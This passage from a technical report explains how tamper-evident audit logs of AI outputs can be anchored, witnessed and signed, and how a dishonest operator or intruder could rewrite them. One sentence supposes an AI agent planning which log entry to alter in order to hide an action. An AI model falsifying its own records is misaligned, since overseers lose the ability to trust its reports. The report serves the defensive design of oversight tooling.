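| Signed digest | The signing key | The signer's key | Anyone with the public key | If the operator had delivered it |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's honesty | Which authority to use | Anyone with its certificate | If someone kept copies |
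| Transparency log | The log operator's honesty | Which log to use | Anyone with the proof | If someone kept copies |
| Public blockchain | The chain's availability and finality | Nothing | Anyone with the entry and its proof | The root does |

"Nothing" is a slight overstatement, because the design requires each recorder to publish the address of its program and its account somewhere else, for instance in a signed document. A customer who doesn't know which account belongs to the company can find thousands of roots on the chain but can't tell which ones matter. The parties don't have to choose a trusted intermediary, which is a real advantage for a customer who signed up through a web page and never negotiated over evidence. Where the company and its auditor already have a contract, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

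### From an upper bound to an interval

An anchor gives only an upper bound on when the company wrote a batch. It could seal a batch today that it wrote last year, and the anchor would still be valid. An anchor can also reveal that the recorder's clock was fast, but not that it was slow. If the clock were ten minutes fast, entry 81 would read 14:13, and an anchor from 14:03:21 would contradict it. If the clock were ten minutes slow, the entry would read 13:53, which is compatible with an anchor at any later time.

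A lower bound requires the entry to contain something that nobody could have known earlier. Bennett (2003), in *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication*, compares this to a kidnapper photographing a hostage with that day's newspaper. A log entry can instead include a value from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule. The beacon described in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* publishes a signed and dated 512-bit number about once a minute. A group including Cloudflare and several universities runs another beacon, drand. Its quicknet network produces a value every three seconds, according to drand's *quicknet is live* (2023).

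Suppose the recorder copies the latest drand value into every entry, and a timestamp authority accurate to one second stamps the root just after the batch closes.

| Event | Time | Evidence that does not depend on the company |
|---|---|---|
| drand publishes the value in entry 81 | 14:02:57 | The beacon's public record |
| The model answers, and the recorder writes entry 81 | 14:03:00 | None |
| The batch closes | 14:03:20 | None |
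| The authority creates its token | 14:03:22 at the latest | The signed token |

The verifier can conclude that somebody completed entry 81 between 14:02:57 and 14:03:22, an interval of 25 seconds. She can now also detect a slow clock, because an entry stamped 13:53 cannot contain a beacon value published at 14:02:57. The first entry in the same batch has a longer interval, from 14:01:39 to 14:03:22, because it was written longer before the anchor. If the beacon published once a minute, on the minute, the newest value available for entry 81 might date from 14:02:00, and its interval would grow to 82 seconds.

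The beacon value has to be in the entry itself. If the recorder put it only in another entry of the same Merkle tree, it would show that the root is recent, but entry 81 could be much older. In a hash chain, the value can be in an earlier entry, because every later entry depends on it. Instead of a beacon value, the company could put the authority's token for the previous batch in the next entry, since nobody could have known that signature in advance. The company's own previous root would not work, because the company could have computed it at any earlier time.

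The lower bound depends on the beacon's numbers being unpredictable. According to Bennett, a beacon's main weakness is that its operator can't prove this to outsiders. The operator may have chosen the numbers long ago and shared them with accomplices. Bennett proposes combining several independent beacons, each of which first publishes a digest of its next number and reveals the number a few seconds later. The combined result is unpredictable if at least one operator is honest. drand addresses the same problem by having many organisations generate each value together, which is meant to prevent any participant from predicting or biasing it.

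### An old answer in a new entry

The 25-second interval shows when the entry was made, not when the model wrote the answer in it. The company could take text the model wrote last month, or text it invented itself, put it in a new entry with a fresh beacon value, and anchor it. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that if time may pass between a document's creation and its stamping, no method can show that the document is recent. In that case, a timestamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document.

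One suggestion is to make the stamp part of the event. For example, a telephone switch could require data from the previous call before it connects the next one. Similarly, the company could build its server so that no answer leaves until the recorder has written an entry. But the company runs the server, so the customer would have to trust that it works this way.

In Bennett's scheme for video, the beacon changes the scene being filmed, either by controlling a projector that lights it or by prompting the person on camera to clap or touch her nose. A forger would have to fake that reaction convincingly in the short interval before the next digest leaves the camera. This protects video because a physical scene is hard to simulate quickly. Text has no such protection, since replacing "yes" with "no" takes almost no time and a language model could write a complete false conversation within 25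 seconds.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals records of AI agents' runs with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle log. The paper states that even with all three, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

Anchoring can nevertheless restrain a dishonest company, because the company may not know in advance which records it will want to falsify. Haber and Stornetta call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if the knowledge or motive needed to falsify it appears only long after its creation. They imagine a firm that stamps all its documents every day and later learns that a few are incriminating, when it is too late to change them. The company in the example produces 86,400 outputs a day, and at 14:03:22 it had no reason to expect a customer to dispute this one. This is probably the best argument for anchoring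 a log whose operator may become a party to a dispute.

The argument doesn't hold when someone has a reason to alter an entry before the batch closes. A filter might flag a dangerous answer as soon as the model produces it, giving the company a motive in time. The company could also program its recorder to record a softened version of every answer of a certain kind. An AI agent trying to hide an action can plan which entry to change before that entry exists.

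### The Agent Flight Recorder experiments

Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their full system detected all four kinds of attack, and they also measured what each layer adds. Their adversary takes over the agent's machine at time t_c and then attempts those attacks. They assume that at least one of three things remains intact: the anchored roots, the verifier's keys and any outside monitoring, or a copy of the log that left the machine before t_c.

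They built five configurations, each of which adds one layer to the one before. The first writes plain JSON. The second uses structured events in a fixed binary encoding, the third adds a hash chain, the fourth adds Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and the fifth adds anchoring on a blockchain. They attacked simulated logs of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. The table gives the share of attacks the verifier detected and the time the system took to record one event, in microseconds.

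| Configuration | Edits and deletions | Reordering | Second history | Median time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 | 30.7 |
| Structured events | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 | 76.8 |
| Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 | 4,067.6 |
| Anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 | 30,020.9 |

The last column jumps because one event in every 100 completes a batch, and the system then has to build the tree and, in the full version, sign a blockchain transaction. The 30 milliseconds do not include sending the transaction, which a working system could do in the background. These delays hardly matter for an agent whose tool calls involve a disk or a network.

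The hash chain detected 90% of the edits and deletions only because the simulated tamperer left all the later hashes unchanged. A real intruder with control of the machine would recompute those hashes, and the detection rate would fall to zero. Even in the simulation, the chain missed changes to the last event, one position in ten, because no later event contained its digest.

The same objection applies to the Merkle trees. They reached 100% because an altered event no longer matched the digest the recorder stored when it sealed the batch. An intruder who can also overwrite that digest can rebuild the tree and every later root, and only a root stored outside the machine would reveal the change. The table therefore understates the value of anchoring, which appears to add nothing against edits but is the only layer that would survive a competent intruder.

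The logs also divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last event belonged to a sealed batch. The experiment does not cover an intruder who changes entries before the batch closes, as the administrator did at 14:03:10. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their rates hold only under their stated assumptions about the evidence. They also acknowledge that detecting a log cut short after a compromise requires copies elsewhere. They did not test a timestamp authority or signed digests, so the results do not show that a blockchain is better than a cheaper anchor.

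### Choosing the anchoring window

During the anchoring window, the time between two anchors, someone who controls the log can rewrite entries without leaving a trace in any anchor. A shorter window exposes fewer entries but needs more anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event a second. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a layer-2 chain, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles the results on Ethereum.

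| Events per batch | Window | Anchors | Projected cost on Ethereum | Projected cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 seconds | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

All dollar figures in the table are projections from measured gas, the unit of computation on these chains. One anchor used an average of 91,800 units of gas over 100 transactions on a test network, where the currency has no value. The projections assume gas prices of 30 gwei per unit on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on layer 2, and a price of $2,500 per ether (one billion gwei).

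```
cost of one anchor on Ethereum = 91,800 × 30 × 10^−9 × $2,500   = $6.885
cost of one anchor on layer 2  = 91,800 × 0.01 × 10^−9 × $2,500 = $0.0023
```

The 3,000-fold difference between the chains comes entirely from the two assumed gas prices. At these prices, the company's 864 batches a day would cost about $5,950 on Ethereum and $2 on layer 2. Even if the layer-2 estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, few companies would choose a long window to save the money.

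Many layer-2 chains also have the drawback of relying on a single computer to put transactions in order. If that computer fails or rejects the company's anchors, the company can submit them through Ethereum instead. Earlier anchors stay valid in the meantime, but the window grows until a new one is recorded.

Log entries remain exposed until their batch's anchor is final, which takes longer than filling the batch. If batches have a fixed size, the exposure also depends on traffic. A batch of 100 outputs fills in 100 seconds at one output a second, but would take 50 days for an internal tool that people use twice a day. A company should therefore close a batch after a set time even if it is not full.

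Brömme suggests anchoring routine messages in periodic batches, but anchoring high-impact events such as human approvals, changes of privilege or calls to outside tools immediately. This shortens the window of exposure for the records that would do the most harm if falsified. However, somebody has to decide in advance which events count as high-impact, and an answer that is later disputed may look routine when the model gives it.

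### Late anchors and the need for a watcher

A 100-second window limits an intruder, who usually can't stop the company's anchors without someone noticing, but it doesn't limit the company itself. The company could hold the 14:03 batch open for a week, see which answers customers complain about, rewrite those entries, and then seal and anchor the batch. Every proof would be valid, and the beacon values would not expose the delay, because they are public and the company can copy old ones into entries it writes later.

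Such a delay also defeats the argument that the company can't predict which entries it will want to change, since it gives the company time to find out. The remaining evidence is the anchor's time, which is a week later than the times in the entries. A verifier who notices this should disregard the company's own clock and use the anchor's time as the upper bound for every entry in the batch.

A company can blame a late anchor on an outage or high fees, and it may be telling the truth. In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, agents continue to act when the blockchain is unavailable, so the window of unanchored records grows until the connection returns. They also suggest, as future work, using larger batches when fees rise. Both choices are sensible for an honest operator, but they make late anchors look normal, which gives a dishonest operator an excuse for delay.

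Bindschaedler and colleagues list deliberate delay among the limits of their design. They write that outside monitoring reduces the problem but requires a watcher. To give the watcher something to check, the company should publish an anchoring schedule and keep to it, anchoring an empty batch when nobody uses the model. With one anchor every 100 seconds, a missing root would be apparent within minutes. The watcher could then ask for an explanation while other evidence of an outage still exists, and warn customers to keep their own copies of the answers.

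An outside watcher can monitor a public chain or log without access to the conversations, because the roots and their times are enough. A timestamp authority, however, sends its tokens back to the company, so nobody else would notice a missing token unless the company also had to forward each one to the watcher.

Anyone can do this checking, but nobody is required to, so Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that operators deposit money that others could claim by proving misconduct. A claimant could easily prove that an anchor was late. Proving that the company used the delay to rewrite an entry would still require a copy of the original entry, most likely the customer's.

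## Making sure there is only one history: split views and witnesses

A timestamp authority will stamp both a "yes" and a "no" version of the 14:03 batch, so a company that expects disputes can obtain tokens for both. If the customer complains weeks later, the company can produce the version that suits it and delete the other.

Chaining the batches makes it harder to keep two versions of one. Each sealed root includes the one before, so to keep both versions of the 14:03 batch, the company must also seal and stamp the next batch twice, once after each version. A second batch with two versions would create four chains, and ten such batches would create 1,024, so the company can't keep two versions of every answer and choose between them individually later. But it could maintain two complete histories, one true and one in which a filter has softened every awkward answer, using only 864 extra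 tokens a day.

A log has a single history if its operator can never prove two different entries for the same position. Crosby and Wallach define a closely related property, historical consistency. If a valid proof shows that two signed commitments agree about their shared past, anyone who looks up an earlier position must find the same entry under either commitment. This property applies only when somebody has obtained a proof linking the two commitments, so it doesn't cover commitments that nobody has compared.

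### One place, one identity and one number

To rule out a second history, a verifier must know where the company anchors its log, under which identity, and each batch's number. She must also be able to list every anchor under that identity. Otherwise the company could keep a second history in another place, under another identity, or among anchors she can't see.

A timestamp authority fails the last requirement because it keeps no public list of its tokens. The verifier therefore cannot find out how many roots the authority stamped for the company at 14:03.

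A public blockchain does better, because anyone can list the roots that an account has submitted. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, if one account submits two roots for the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. This rule depends on everyone checking the same account. A company could name one account to the regulator and another to its customers, and each group would find an unbroken series of anchors. The company should therefore name the account where all of them will see it, such as in its published terms of service.

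In June 2026 the IETF, the internet's standards body, published a more general scheme, the SCITT architecture, as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It was written for statements about software, such as component lists and security test results, but its services can register other signed statements too. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes using it for records of requests that an AI system refused.

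Under SCITT, the company would sign each sealed root as a statement that names the company as issuer and its log as subject. A transparency service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its registration policy, and adds it to an append-only structure. The service then returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the structure contains the statement. Anyone with access to the service can then look for every statement with that issuer and subject.

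An audit log would need stricter rules than the architecture imposes:

- A later statement may supersede an earlier one from the same issuer about the same subject. This is useful for a software maker that discovers a flaw, but it would let the company replace yesterday's root. The parties should agree that the first root for each batch number counts.
- The order of statements in the service need not match the order in which the issuer signed them, so the batch number must be part of the signed statement.
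- Different people may rely on different services. The company could register the "yes" root with one and the "no" root with another, so the parties should name the service in advance.

Listing anchors also takes work. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a project that wants to monitor a public log of software signatures for entries made under its signing identity but not by its own releases. This is meant to detect anyone else using that identity, but the same search would reveal a second root for the 14:03 batch. Rekor v2, the newer version of that log, has no search index. Sigstore, which runs the log, says in *Rekor v2 GA* that a separate service will eventually replace the index. Until then, anyone who wants a complete list must read the log's entries.

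### A public log with two branches

Listing the anchors in a public log is useful only if everyone sees the same log. The log's provider regularly signs a tree head, which consists of the Merkle root and the number of entries. A dishonest provider could keep two trees that are identical until 14:03, then add the "yes" root to one and the "no" root to the other. It would show the first tree to the regulator and the second to the customer's expert.

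Neither would notice anything wrong. Each could obtain a valid inclusion proof for the company's root and confirm every week that the log had only grown, because nobody has rewritten either branch. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation and require services to use a data structure that rules it out, but they leave its details to other specifications. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional. A valid receipt therefore shows that the company's root is in a tree the service signed, which may not be the tree that other people see.

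A consistency proof exposes the fraud when someone requests it across the two branches. Using the labels from the four-entry tree described earlier, suppose the customer's expert holds a tree head for three entries and the regulator holds one for four. The provider must supply the digests c, d and g, from which they calculate both roots:

```
root of 3 entries = H(1 ‖ g ‖ c)
root of 4 entries = H(1 ‖ g ‖ H(1 ‖ c ‖ d))
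```

The third entry's digest, c, appears in both lines. If that entry is the "no" root in the expert's tree and the "yes" root in the regulator's, the provider needs one value of c that fits both, which the hash function makes infeasible to find.

A provider that fails to supply the proof might blame a technical fault. It cannot use that excuse when two signed tree heads have the same number of entries but different roots. The expert and the regulator could not have forged either tree head without the provider's key, so the two together also show that the provider is responsible, unless somebody has stolen the key.

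These comparisons use so little data that they can be made often. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might require 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event is present. Their tree requires 3 kilobytes, and its consistency proofs also grow slowly as the log grows.

### Gossip

Someone still has to compare the two tree heads. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients and auditors exchange the commitments they receive, a practice known as gossip. No single auditor has to check every commitment, as long as at least one auditor checks each. Alternatively, the logger can publish its commitments where all auditors see the same copy.

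A working example is the Go programming language's Checksum Database, an append-only log of the digests of published Go code. Andrew Ayer has run Source Spotter, an independent auditor of this log, since 2020. According to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, programmers can upload the tree head stored on their computer with one command, and the auditor returns its assessment. In February 2026, Source Spotter had verified a tree of 50,138,204 entries and had no backlog.

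Source Spotter also checks that the database never lists two digests for the same version of a piece of code. An AI company's log needs a similar check, because an inclusion proof shows that an entry is present but doesn't rule out a contradictory entry elsewhere in the log. The company could record "yes" as entry 81 and "no" as entry 82, give both the same request number, and later reveal whichever it preferred. Everyone would see the same tree, so comparing tree heads would not reveal the conflict. An auditor would have to check all the records for duplicate request numbers.

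Gossip detects a split view only after somebody has relied on it, and only if people take part. Few chatbot customers would run a command to upload a tree head, so their software would have to do it for them.

### Witnesses

Witnesses make the comparison before anyone relies on the log. A witness receives a new tree head with a proof that it extends the last one the witness signed. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its own signature and stores the new head. The customer's software then rejects any tree head without enough of these signatures.

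transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but that ruling out a split view takes a group. An honest witness will not sign two branches. However, two verifiers who rely on different witnesses may still be on different branches, and a dishonest witness may sign both.

Witnesses could also sign the company's sealed roots directly. To check a new root, a witness would hash the latest batch's Merkle root together with the last sealed root it had signed, and sign the new root if the result matched. A witness that had been offline for a day would need 864 batch roots of 32 bytes each to catch up, less than 28 kilobytes in total. Because it would see only digests, it would learn nothing about the conversations and could not tell whether the answers in them were true.

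### How many witnesses must collude

Suppose there are n witnesses, and every verifier requires signatures from k of them. To create a split view, a dishonest log provider needs k signatures on each of two branches, or 2k in total. Only n witnesses exist, so at least 2k − n of them must sign both branches. Honest witnesses never do that, which means that the number of dishonest witnesses, f, must satisfy:

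f ≥ 2k − n

With ten witnesses and seven required signatures, a split view needs at least four colluding witnesses, and four are enough. The provider shows one branch to three of the six honest witnesses and the other branch to the remaining three. The four colluders sign both, so each branch has seven signatures.

A higher threshold makes collusion harder but leaves the log more vulnerable to outages. With n witnesses and a threshold of k, the log stalls when more than n − k witnesses are offline.

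| Signatures required out of 10 | Colluders needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

With ten witnesses, requiring five signatures gives no protection against a split view, because the provider can show a different history to each half, even if all ten are honest. Each additional signature required means that two more witnesses must collude to split the log, but also that one fewer can be absent. Dishonest witnesses can also stall the log by refusing to sign. If seven signatures are required, it takes four dishonest witnesses to split or stall the log. At eight, three could stall it, and at six, two could split it, so seven is the best choice for a company that worries equally about both.

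The formula applies only when all verifiers use the same list of witnesses. If the customer and the regulator each require seven signatures from a list of ten, but their lists share only eight names, two colluding witnesses are enough for the provider to show them different histories. If the lists share only six names, the provider needs no colluders. It can get each branch signed by the four witnesses found only on that verifier's list and by a different three of the six shared witnesses.

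The formula also assumes that honest witnesses keep a record of what they signed. A witness that loses its data or restores it from an old backup may mistakenly sign a second branch, so it counts as a colluder in the calculation.

### Why ten witnesses may count as one

The threshold is meant to count independent decisions, but separate machines don't always provide them. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small dedicated machines with open hardware and software. It also acknowledges that the devices form a single "reputational unit", because one team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network. The custodians make it harder to coerce that team, but a verifier would be wrong to count them as 15 separate organisations. If one organisation controls four of ten witnesses, it can supply all the collusion that a split view needs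 under a seven-signature threshold.

A shared host causes a similar problem. Geomys, which develops log software called Sunlight, runs a witness for testing new versions. Geomys discloses in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that this witness runs on the same machine as the company's production certificate logs and in the same process as its test logs. An intruder who took over that machine might control both a log and one of its witnesses. Geomys describes the witness as a staging service likely to encounter bugs, so the arrangement is reasonable for that purpose, but a verifier should not count the witness as independent of those logs.

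Witnesses with different owners and hosts may still run the same software, so a single flaw could make all of them sign a bad tree head. The verifier's software can fail too. PT Security's *PT-2026-57022 · Go · Github.Com/Sigstore/Sigstore-Go* (2026) describes a flaw in a library for checking software signatures. Users could require proof from several logs, but the library counted entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement by forging several entries. Cosign, a popular tool from the same project, was unaffected only because it required proof from just one log.

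OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026) records another flaw in the code that checks Go's Checksum Database, this one from August 2026. A malicious server between a programmer and the database could forge parts of the tree and deliver altered code. Examining the log could not reveal the attack, and more witnesses would not have helped, because the log was correct and the faulty check ran on the programmer's computer.

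### Witness networks in 2026

Witnessing works, but the public networks are still largely being tested. In April 2026, Google listed development and staging witnesses, which it ran on a best-effort basis, and said it was still preparing a production witness. It warned that it might reset the development witnesses without notice. A reset could erase a witness's record of what it has signed, which could lead even an honest witness to sign two branches.

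*Certificate Transparency*, by the network operator IPng, described a similar situation in June 2026, with testing and staging witnesses in service and a production witness under construction. Capacity doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since IPng's staging witness accepts 100 requests a second, enough for 10,000 companies that each seal a batch every 100 seconds.

Logs' support for witnessing is also incomplete. According to transparency-dev's *Releases*, TesseraCT, a program for running certificate logs, can now publish tree heads with signatures from the witness network. When Sigstore launched Rekor v2, it promised that witnessing would soon be part of the log. It had planned to make this version the default for its public service, but has since decided to keep the older version as the default for the foreseeable future because the new one requires changes to users' software. Rekor v2 also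 no longer returns signed timestamps, so a company that used it to show a single history would still need a timestamp authority to show the time.

An AI company could ask these networks to witness its log today, but it should not make a legal guarantee depend on staging services. Until production witnesses are available, it could arrange for its auditor, an industry body and a few large customers to run their own witnesses. Large customers are well suited to this because a false history would harm them.

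### When logs have failed

Certificate logs have the best-documented failures, probably because outsiders read them continuously. When a log accepts a website's certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which browsers treat as evidence that the certificate is public or soon will be.

One of these failures was an inconsistency of the kind witnesses are meant to prevent. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported that a log run by the security company Venafi had signed tree heads that did not agree. The log also gave him a different certificate at position 90,160 from the one he had recorded there before. He could notice this only because he had kept his own records; a first-time reader would have had nothing to compare the log with. Whatever the cause, no one could still rely on the log's signatures to show that its tree heads all described the same history.

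In May 2020, an attacker used a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, to reach the signing key of DigiCert's CT2 log. DigiCert itself discovered the break-in about a day later. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote that the attacker did not seem to realise what he had access to, but that any timestamp from the log after 7 pm the previous evening was suspect. DigiCert shut the log down. Even the 7 pm limit is uncertain, because a thief with the key could backdate signatures. A verifier would be safer relying on a tree head that others had seen before the theft.

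O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Google's Chrome browser cannot tell whether a log misbehaved by accident or on purpose. Chrome prepares for such misbehaviour by requiring timestamps from more than one log for each certificate.

This rule proved useful a year later, when a single bit changed in the stored digest of one entry in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. The log had already built later tree heads on the damaged digest. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reported that Google's monitoring and other observers had both detected the error. DigiCert could not repair the log, because that required finding an input that produced the damaged digest. Andrew Ayer pointed out that the log could never again provide entries that matched any tree head beyond number 65,562,066, and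 that nobody could check the timestamp issued for that entry. Yet *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) predicted no effect on web users or website operators.

A second copy of a log can save data that would otherwise be lost permanently. In March 2022, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt found damaged data in its Oak 2022 log. Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* (2022) describes how its engineers compared 3,483 suspicious entries with an independent mirror run by Google, identified 370 corrupted ones, and retrieved the correct data from the mirror. An AI company's log can be damaged in the same way. Without an outside copy, a verifier who finds that a proof fails cannot tell a faulty disk from a deliberate edit.

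Recovery from a break-in can also look like fraud. The SCITT architecture allows a service that has lost control of its key to roll its log back to a point before the compromise and continue with a new key. To a witness, this looks the same as a split view, because the new tree head does not extend the last one the witness signed. If the service's announcement and the old tree heads are public, others can check that the service removed only what it said it removed. After the rollback, the company would have to register the lost roots again, with later timestamps.

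A blockchain's recent history can also change. In a reorganisation, the computers that maintain the chain abandon some recent blocks in favour of a competing branch, and an anchor in an abandoned block disappears unless a later block includes it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues list reorganisations among the conditions that could undermine their guarantees. If the company submitted two roots for the same batch, a reorganisation could reverse which one came first, so a verifier should wait until the block is final before applying their rule.

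### From one trusted party to several

Without anchors, the customer with the disputed 14:03 answer has to trust that the company kept only one version of its log. With ten independent witnesses and a threshold of seven, she only has to trust that fewer than four of them are colluding with the company. This is a much weaker assumption, but it protects her only if her software checks the signatures and uses the same list of witnesses as everyone else's. If the log has no witnesses, she depends on somebody comparing her tree head with other people's.

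On the web, browsers enforce much of this. Chrome rejects certificates without enough valid timestamps and stops accepting logs that fail its requirements. An AI company's customers have no similar software to reject unwitnessed audit logs, so a contract or a regulator would have to require witnesses and specify who compares the views of the log that different parties receive. Anchoring replaces trust in the operator with trust that enough outside parties do not collude and that at least one of them checks the log.

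## Hardware security modules: what a protected signing key proves

Anchors and witnesses fix a date and a single version for whatever root the company signs. The signature ties that root to the company, but only while nobody else can use the private key. If the key is a file on an ordinary server, an intruder can copy it in a second, and the company may never notice, because the original is still there. The intruder can then sign as the company from their own computer for as long as verifiers accept the key. Keeping the key in an HSM is meant to prevent this copying.

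### How the module guards the key

The module generates the key pair internally, from a physical source of random numbers, and releases only the public key. Once the owner marks the private key as non-exportable, no command returns it in readable form. Owners can also import a key generated elsewhere, but the computer that generated it may still hold a copy.

An outsider can't see whether a company's signing key was created inside the module or whether it can be copied out, so many modules offer key attestation. The manufacturer installs a separate key in each module and certifies it. The module uses this key to sign a statement that the company's signing key was created inside the module and cannot leave it. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer then doesn't have to take the company's word for either claim.

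The recorder has to log in with a password, a certificate or a token before it can request a signature. Modules separate this role from that of the administrators, who create accounts and set the rules for each key. The module can require a quorum, such as three of five smartcard holders, for sensitive operations like restoring a backup. Companies rarely require a quorum for routine signatures because, at one batch every 100 seconds, three people would have to approve 864 signatures a day.

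Most modules also log their own use, including logins, changes to accounts and, on some models, every signature.

Laboratories test modules against FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four levels. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, such as broken seals. Level 3 requires the module to identify individual users and erase its secret keys when someone opens its cover. Level 4 adds protection against attacks that manipulate voltage or temperature. A certificate applies to particular versions of the hardware and firmware in an approved configuration. It does not establish who has the login or what they submit for signing.

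### Signing the 14:03 batch

The company's module takes part in sealing the disputed batch for only a moment:

1. At 14:03:20 the recorder closes the batch and computes the sealed root R.
2. It logs in to the module, or uses a session that is already open.
3. It sends the 32 bytes of R and the name of the signing key.
4. The module checks that this account may sign with this key, computes the signature, adds a line to its usage log and returns the result.
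5. The recorder stores the signature and sends it to the anchor with R.

The hardware security module receives only a digest of the 100 log entries in a batch, so it can't detect an edit made before the batch closed. It would also sign a digest of data unrelated to the log.

### From a valid signature to what the model said

Suppose the company's lawyer argues that because the signature verifies, the model must have answered "no". The argument has four steps:

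1. The private key exists only in the module.
2. Therefore the module made this signature.
3. The module signs only what the authorised recorder submits.
4. The recorder submits only what the model produced.

| Step | Evidence an outsider can check | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key attestation, and records of how the company created the key | An imported key, a backup elsewhere, or a flaw in key generation |
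| 2 | The signature itself, if step 1 holds | A forgery, which the signature algorithm makes infeasible |
| 3 | The module's accounts and usage log, if the company shares them | A stolen login, or malicious software on the recorder's machine |
| 4 | Nothing in the module | A false report from the capture point, an altered recorder, or an edit before the batch closes |

The HSM supports the first two steps, but the last two depend on the host, the machine that runs the recorder and sends requests to the module. Step 3 depends on the host even though the module checks a login, because the login is stored on the host and anyone who controls the host can use it. Accepting requests only from the host's network address doesn't help, because an attacker who controls the host sends requests from that same address.

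In a proposal for recording refused requests, Kamimura suggests using a hardware security module (HSM) for the signing keys of systems that need the highest assurance. Kamimura still treats the AI system as only partially trusted, and accepts that a record establishes "that a refusal was claimed and when". A signed answer likewise establishes that the answer was claimed and when.

### Using a key without stealing it

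The main benefit of an HSM for an audit log is that an intruder who gains control of the recorder's host can't make new signatures once the company has shut him out and changed the login. If the key were stored in a file, he could copy it and keep signing until the company revoked the key and every verifier learned of the revocation.

But during those six hours, he can have the module sign almost anything. The host writes the dates in the entries, so he can just as easily sign a false batch dated last March. Only outside evidence, such as the lack of a March anchor for that batch, would expose it.

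He can also save signatures for later. If the module makes 1,000 signatures a second, he can collect 21.6 million in six hours, enough to sign every batch for the next 68 years. Chaining stops him from inserting these batches into the real log, because he can't predict the company's future roots. But he can build a rival history that branches off on Tuesday, with valid signatures throughout. He could present a false batch from it months after losing access, and verifiers would have to detect it as a split view.

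The company could detect this abuse by comparing the number of signatures in the module's usage log with the number of batches. A day with 864 batches should produce 864 signatures, so any extra ones need an explanation. This check doesn't reveal an intruder who replaces a true root with a false one before signing, because the total stays the same. It also requires a copy of the usage log that the intruder can't alter.

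### DigiNotar

The Dutch company DigiNotar issued certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. It kept its signing keys in networked HSMs in a secured room. According to Fox-IT's final forensic report, *Black Tulip* (2012), an intruder broke into the company's outer web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July. The intruder tried to create false certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

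Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them, issued for Google's domains, to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

The intruder didn't need to extract a key to do this. A key in the HSM could sign only after staff activated it with smartcards. But some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals, so their keys had to stay active. An intruder with administrator rights on such a server could use the key too. An AI company that seals a batch every 100 seconds also needs a key that is always active, so it has the same weakness.

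The module's own log might have shown how often the intruder used the keys. This model had limited logging, and its manufacturer recommended sending the logs to a separate server, which DigiNotar hadn't done. The module kept its logs only briefly and deleted them whenever it was turned off, so investigators recovered nothing useful. The certificate software stored its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder had deleted or altered records. On one server, logging stopped for eight hours during the night of 2 July. Fox-IT concluded that suspicious log entries could suggest what had happened, but that a lack of them was not evidence that nothing had happened.

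DigiNotar discovered the break-in through a simpler check, an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its administrative records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it showed a mismatch. An audit log could use the same kind of check by comparing signatures with batches.

### Old signatures after a key is revoked

DigiNotar's earlier certificates became unreliable too. Fox-IT found that the certificate-issuing software may have been able to issue a certificate with the same serial number and validity dates as a genuine earlier one, differing only in its public key and the identifier derived from it, so a certificate's date could not prove that it was issued before the break-in. Fox-IT made an exception for certificates used in card payments, because DigiNotar reported that the smartcard for that key had been in a vault throughout.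 The company had no records of when staff had activated the other keys.

An AI company that revokes its signing key has to explain why, so that verifiers know which old signatures they can still trust. If the company is only replacing an ageing key, verifiers can continue to accept the old signatures. If someone has misused the key, they can rely only on signatures with an outside timestamp from before the break-in, as they would if the key had been stolen.

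The timestamp also matters when the company is dishonest. A company that regrets signing a batch could report a break-in and claim that an intruder signed it. An anchor dating the signature to months before the alleged break-in would disprove that claim.

### Bybit

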